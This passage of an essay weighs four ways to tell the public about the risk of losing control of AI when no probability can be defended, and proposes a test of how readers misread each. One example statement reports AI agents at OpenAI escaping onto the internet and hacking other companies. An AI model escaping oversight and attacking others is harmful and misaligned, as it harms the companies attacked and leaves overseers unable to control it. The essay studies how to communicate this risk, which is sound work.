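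Ignorance and high stakes alone don't justify acting on a risk. Nobody can put a defensible probability on a hostile alien fleet arriving next year either, and the stakes would be just as high, but few people want a government programme to prepare for it. The argument "nobody knows how likely this is, so we should find out before going further" is reasonable if the speaker also gives a positive reason to take the danger seriously, such as that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people without a proven way to control them. Otherwise, listeners can fairly reply that the same argument would justify preparing for anything.

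Some people may also avoid a subject because they expect that learning about it will oblige them to act. Gowers admits that he resisted reading about extinction by AI because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. For such a person, "nobody knows" is a convenient reason to stop thinking about the risk, and a demand for action might make it more convenient. Gowers overcame his reluctance after agreeing to join the panel, which committed him only to thinking about the question. This is one person's experience, but a small first request may be safer than a large one.

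### One statement in four versions

Suppose a researcher believes that no probability can be defended and wants to tell the public about loss of control over AI, as the International AI Safety Report defines it. The figures in the first two versions are only for illustration.

- **A number:** "I think there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI by 2050."
- **A range:** "The chance that people will lose control of AI by 2050 is between 1% and 50%."
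- **"Nobody knows":** "Nobody knows how likely it is that people will lose control of AI."
- **Known, unknown and being done:** "In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and hacked other companies. Nobody knows whether people could lose control of more capable systems for good, or how likely that is, so nobody can promise that it won't happen. Researchers are looking for ways to keep such systems under control, but they have not shown that any of them will work."

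This researcher could not honestly give the first version as it stands. Adding "this is my guess, and I can't show that it is better than anyone else's" would make it truthful, if the researcher does lean towards 10%. The second version rules out both 0.5% and 60%, and the researcher has no grounds for either limit.

The third version is true if it means that no method yields a probability. It is also short enough that an editor can't easily cut it into something false. But it leaves listeners to find their own reason to think the danger is worth mentioning.

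The fourth version is true only while its facts are current. Its sentence about OpenAI comes from Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a follow-up to the book of the same name. They are campaigners who want to alarm readers, so a speaker should check such incidents against the companies' own reports. A speaker who also cites the International AI Safety Report's more reassuring finding about existing systems should add that it dates from February 2026, before these incidents.

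| Version | Likely misreading | Basis for expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Someone has measured the risk. | Headlines treated Hubinger's estimate this way. How many readers do so is untested. |
| A range | The chance is about 25%, and experts agree on the limits. | People's best estimates for climate phrases were usually near the middle of their ranges. Untested for AI. |
| "Nobody knows" | The chance is zero, or it is even. | Huang went from "unscientific" to 0%. How common either misreading is remains untested. |
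| Known, unknown and being done | The hacking was nearly a catastrophe, or researchers have the problem in hand. | A judgement from the wording alone. Untested. |

The fourth version seems the best of these for a speaker with no defensible probability, mainly because it includes the sentence "nobody can promise that it won't happen". That sentence follows from the speaker's ignorance, and it contradicts the idea that the risk is zero without suggesting a figure. It could also be added to the third version when there is room for only one sentence. It may frighten some people more than the evidence warrants, and no experiment has tested it.

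The order of the points in the fourth version is also a guess. Shoppers who read two conflicting estimates tended to give the later one more weight, so the statement ends with the limits of the research rather than the fact that research is under way. A news report might still quote only "researchers are looking for ways to keep such systems under control". The speaker could guard against that by putting the reservation first: "Nobody has shown how to keep such systems under control, though researchers are working on it."

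A test would show which of the four versions people misunderstand least. Each person would read one version, then say whether the speaker thinks the chance is zero, small, about even or large, or has no view of its size. "No view" is the correct answer for the last two versions. Asking separately how worried people are would show whether a version keeps them from answering "zero" only by frightening them.
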